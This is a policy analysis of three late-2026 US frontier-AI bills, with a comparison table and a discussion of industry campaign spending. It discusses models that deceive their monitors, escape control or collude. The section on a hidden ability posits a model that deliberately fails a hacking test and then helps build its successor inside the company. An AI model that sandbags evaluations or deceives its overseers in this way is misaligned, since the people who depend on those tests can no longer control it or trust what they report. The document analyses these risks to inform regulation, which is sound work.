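The clearest links between spending and sponsorship involve two House Republicans. Defending Our Values spent $998,739 supporting Celeste Maloy of Utah (Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*). In December, Maloy co-sponsored one of the strongest AI safety proposals yet. American Mission spent $260,000 in May supporting Jay Obernolte of California, whose discussion draft would override many state AI laws.

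In both cases the donors may have chosen a politician who already agreed with them. Maloy had worked for Chris Stewart, who leads Defending Our Values, before winning his old House seat, so Stewart probably knew her views well. Obernolte had worked on AI policy for years. Better evidence of influence would be a member who changed position after receiving support, or a comparison showing that members backed by AI money sponsored different bills from otherwise similar members without it.

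Fear among lawmakers is harder to detect, because a member who quietly drops a bill leaves no record of the decision. Lieu and Moran still introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a month after Bores lost, and several senators tried to pass safety bills in September. But some of their colleagues may have stayed silent because of the New York race.

If industry money did slow federal rules, it may have done so more through the White House than through congressional races. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to Trump's 2025 inauguration brought clear policy "returns". Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* reports another $6 million from technology and AI companies to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC. Trump's opposition was a serious obstacle to the Senate talks. But he also had economic reasons to favour the industry,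 and his administration restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 despite Brockman's support for Trump's allies.

By December, preemption looked less likely than it had when the spending began. Hashim and colleagues wrote that none of the three most serious frontier AI bills before Congress would override stronger state laws, and called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. The election may have contributed to that shift, as may the summer's hacking incidents.

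## Three bills at the end of 2026

By the first week of December 2026, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous frontier model without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan (D-MA) had revised the FRONTIER Act from July. According to releases on Targeted News Service, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff (D-CA) announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

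Hashim and colleagues explain that all three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation system for advanced AI. The bills differ on who would test the models, whether a model must meet a federal safety standard, and how much of this would apply before a company starts using a model internally.

### From the June draft to the December revision

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that the idea had already brought Trahan significant pushback. Three years is much shorter than the ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025, but it would have covered the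 years that mattered most to anyone who expected dangerous systems before 2029.

In return, large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire private "independent verification organizations" to check them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI would have licensed these organizations and received reports of safety incidents. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of an incident, unlike those in state laws, left out models that deceive their developers. A company might therefore have lost its duty to report a scheming model to California without gaining a duty to report it to the federal government.

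Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but considered it "net-negative" as written because of its effect on state laws.

The sponsors introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post by someone who had praised the draft, called the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. The sponsors kept only the material on frontier safety and narrowed the override of state laws, according to a release on Capitol Releases. They also added deception to the list of incidents and replaced CAISI as the regulator with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, apparently without Senate confirmation.

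Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower override and the auditing provisions in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft would have barred retaliation against whistleblowers, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Such protection is useful against scheming because a developer's staff will usually be the first to see a model deceive its monitors, and their employer may prefer not to disclose it.

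Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in force, which meets Bullock's main objection. But the bill has lost its Republican support as a result, at least for now. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican sponsors for the July version: Obernolte, Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida. In early December Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan said the two were still talking. Hashim and colleagues described SAFE as the only bipartisan bill of the three.

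Preemption probably explains much of this. In a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, even Scott Peters of California, one of the Democratic sponsors, had praised the July bill for replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform ones.

### What FRONTIER would require

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A frontier developer is any organization that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A very large one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Trahan may have changed some of these details in the revision.

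Large developers would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had done so. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organization to assess whether the plan was good enough. Otherwise, a company could pass its audit by following a poor plan.

Under the revenue tests, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would not count as large, however powerful its models were. This could exempt a company that aimed to build superintelligence before selling any product. The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The same problem would arise if developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power.

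The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of these ways:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
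- evading the control of its developer or user.

Any "loss of control" of a frontier model is a critical safety incident under the bill, even if nobody gets hurt. But the bill does not define the phrase. A company might read it as covering only a model that escapes to outside servers, while the Under Secretary might include any agent that ignores a command to stop.

Deception is also an incident if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke deception. This is close to California's rule, so the federal government would learn about the same kind of scheming that the state already asks developers to report.

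The verification organizations would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $2 billion in benefits, but the model could also cause $500 billion in damage. If the chance of that damage were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $500 million and the verifier could accept the risk. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $5 billion and the verifier should reject it. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of a severe loss of control well enough to tell these two cases apart, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

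Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. In the July text, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, but not for how safe the models must be.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees this flexibility as a strength because capabilities and best practices keep changing. By contrast, the foundation had criticized the testing programme in S. 2938.

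### Approval before release under MONITOR

Schiff's bill would create a licensing system. A private verification organization would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer could release it only after getting approval. Under FRONTIER, a company could release a model unless the government blocked it.

The difference would matter most when officials were busy or unsure. If developers finished ten models in a month and officials could review only four, the other six could go on sale under FRONTIER but would have to wait under MONITOR. A long queue would hurt developers and customers who wanted to use the models to find flaws in their own software.

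Licensing has a particular advantage against scheming. Evidence that a model is hiding something will often be ambiguous, such as an odd drop in its scores or a few strange lines in its written reasoning. A licensing official could withhold approval until the developer explained such signs. An official who had to justify blocking the model might need stronger evidence, especially if the company went to court.

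But without clear criteria and deadlines, the same discretion could let an administration hold up a model from a company it disliked.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) warned that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and gave this as one reason for a law. Schiff considered truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and wanted a law to require them at every company. SAFE would also put monitors inside companies, but they would work for the government.

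### Government evaluators and limits on growth under SAFE

SAFE stands for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence. The bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the draft text two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments.

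Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would also have to report incidents and could face civil penalties.

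These terms closely match the minimum the coalition behind ARI's September letter demanded. FRONTIER lacks the binding standards the coalition called for in that letter, and MONITOR requires approval for release but not for internal use.

SAFE would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If SAFE had been in force in July, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for the cost of cleaning up after OpenAI's agents. It probably would not have had to prove recklessness, which Senator Josh Hawley's plan would require. The idea has some support elsewhere in the House, where a Democrat proposed a draft on 7 October to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

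The most unusual part of SAFE deals with how fast AI improves. CAISI could make a company set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models, and could require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as giving CAISI enough power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors without people.

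A limit on capabilities might require a company to take at least six months to double the length of the software tasks its best model can finish. A limit on inputs might cap the computing power the company uses for training in a year.

Limits on inputs are probably more reliable where scheming is a concern, since a model could make capabilities appear to grow more slowly than they did but couldn't hide how much computing its training used. However, a limit on inputs becomes looser as methods improve, because a company may get twice as much progress from the same computing. CAISI would have to update the limit regularly.

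A human oversight rule would also need careful wording, because a person who approves 500 experiments an hour provides little oversight, even if the rule requires them to sign off on each one.

The evaluators might be hard to find. CAISI's current budget would pay for only about 21 people. If it sent them all to the six companies that signed the September accord, each company would get three or four, and nobody would be left to test Chinese models or write standards. SAFE would need much more money than Congress has so far given federal AI testing.

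### How the bills compare

The thresholds, incident list and dates for FRONTIER in this table come from the July text. The fine comes from the June draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported it.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers that spend and earn more | The most advanced models | Frontier models |
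| Loss of control and scheming | Developers report loss of control and some deception | Schiff cites loss of control as a reason to legislate | CAISI can require human oversight and limit automated AI research |
| Who tests | Licensed private organizations | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Standards | Minimum requirements for safety plans, but no binding safety standards | Models need approval | Models must meet government standards |
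| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, with emergency orders as well |
| Penalties | $1 million per violation | Refusal of approval prevents release | Civil penalties, and liability to third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Start | Rules within 180 days, and plans and audits within a year | Approvals depend on setting up the new regulator | Emergency powers almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |
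| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |

### A model that hides an ability and stays inside the company

Suppose a company has spent $12 billion and earned $8 billion in three years. It trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The model is very good at hacking but deliberately does badly on the company's hacking test. The company never releases it and uses it only to write code and run experiments for the next model.

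Under FRONTIER's July text, the company is a very large developer, so it must have a safety plan that covers how it decides whether to use a model internally. Its verification organization would assess that plan and might point out that the tests were too easy to cheat. But if nobody noticed the cheating, the company would conclude that the model was safe to use.

If the company later discovered the deception, it might have to report it. The hacking test was designed to measure an ability, not to provoke deception, so the exemption for tests probably wouldn't apply. The company could still argue that failing a test on purpose is different from subverting its controls or monitoring. That argument seems weak if the company used the test to decide which controls the model needed, but the bill's wording allows it.

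MONITOR would help least, because it requires approval to release a model, and the company never plans to release this one. If the company later decided to, the verification organization would test a model that might hide the ability again. By then, the model could have spent a year working on its successor. President Trump's June order has the same gap.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before the company started using it. They might also miss the ability, since a model that can fool its developer may be able to fool them too. But some of SAFE's other rules would not depend on the test result. If CAISI had required a person to authorize every large training run, the model would not be allowed to start one alone, even after passing every test. The limits on computing would still apply.

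SAFE therefore handles this case best, though only once its main provisions are in force.

### The 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the evaluators and standards might not be in place until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. A developer could build several generations of models in those 18 months.

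The emergency power covers only part of the gap. Jacobs described it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but somebody would have to know about the danger to use it, and nobody would know in the case above.

The reasons for the delay are partly practical. Officials would have to write standards for problems such as deception, which researchers still don't know how to measure reliably, and hire enough evaluators to apply them. Agencies also normally have to publish proposed rules and consider comments, and a court may strike down rules that an agency rushed. FRONTIER is faster partly because it leaves more of the work to private organizations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three sets of rules, each due within 180 days.

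A better schedule for SAFE might start with the simpler duties. Within a few months, companies could begin reporting incidents and letting evaluators observe, since neither requires a finished safety standard. The evaluators would then know more when they helped write the standard.

### Can private verifiers be independent?

FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on private organizations to judge powerful companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims currently rest on tests run by developers or by outside vendors the developers choose. It recommends a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund them independently.

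FRONTIER's July text deals with part of this problem. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding, and explain how it would test companies' safety measures. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the organization had verified proved too dangerous, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

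Fathom, which supports the bill, likes this arrangement because several organizations could compete to improve their methods while the government kept the power to remove bad organizations. Trahan's office made a similar argument for the June draft, saying private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator.

Competition could also weaken oversight if companies looked for the most lenient verifier. The threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent because catastrophes are rare. A lax verifier might collect fees for ten years before one of its clients had a serious accident, if one ever did. It would help if the government chose each company's verifier, or secretly repeated a sample of the tests to see what the verifier had missed.

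SAFE avoids the problem of fees by using government staff, but those staff might have conflicts of interest too. An evaluator who works beside a company's engineers for years may come to share their views or hope for a job there. A political appointee could also press evaluators to soften a finding, which is a reasonable worry after the pause in CAISI's published reviews.

Industry critics of the June draft objected to its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", the Washington Examiner reported. Outside examiners need access to valuable secrets, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. But a verifier who sees only a model's finished answers will often learn too little about scheming to be useful.

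### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft covered models that evade their developers' controls, but the word "imminent" would have made it hard for officials to act on a model that appeared to be hiding something, because they might not have known when it would cause harm.

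The draft would have allowed companies to pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and it would have overridden some state laws. The draft angered many safety advocates, including Hashim. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic responded that it would revise the draft.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined much tougher legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause in AI development.

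Under that rule, a company that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it to help build a successor until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May if the wait was 90 days. Testers could use the time to look for hidden abilities before the model influenced its successor. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

SAFE comes closest to these proposals. It would put evaluators inside companies, and CAISI could probably use its power over capability growth to impose a similar wait. FRONTIER and MONITOR would provide outside testing but no comparable limits on development.

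David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This means an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic's experts would probably strongly influence the technical standards. If those standards resembled what Anthropic already does, its rivals would have to change more than it would.

The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A wait of up to 90 days would mainly affect companies with much stronger new models, including Anthropic, and a competitor a few months behind could use that time to catch up. FRONTIER's July thresholds also exempt small firms from the main duties, and SAFE's liability rule could be very expensive for a company with millions of agents in use.

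Sacks's criticism applies more clearly to the October draft, which would have protected developers from state laws and limited when the government could block a model. Congress can reduce the danger by setting thresholds high enough to spare start-ups and keeping companies from choosing their own examiners. It can judge whether a proposal is good without trusting Amodei's motives.

### Prospects in 2027

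There is almost no time left to pass the three proposals in this Congress, so all three would have to start again when the new one meets on 3 January. LegiScan shows H.R. 9925 still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee is also due to consider it. SAFE was still a discussion draft in early December.

The House looks more promising. Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer will all be in the new Democratic majority, and their bills are similar enough to combine. A combined bill could have FRONTIER's licensed verifiers do most of the testing and place SAFE's government evaluators at the few companies with the most dangerous models.

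The Senate will be harder, because a bill would still need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Maloy's sponsorship of SAFE shows that a House Republican can accept strong rules without preemption, but she is only one member. The July version of FRONTIER, which offered the industry some relief from state laws, had three Republican sponsors. Trahan may have to restore part of that relief to win Obernolte back, and could then lose the support of some groups that welcomed the revision.

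Trump could also veto a bill. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. All three new bills would impose such requirements. The administration has since restricted some models itself, so it might accept a narrow law that confirmed its power to do this. It would be much less likely to accept liability for developers or limits on how quickly AI can improve.

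Committee hearings and a House vote on some version of these bills therefore seem fairly likely in 2027. SAFE is unlikely to become law in its current form unless there is another serious incident or the White House changes its position.
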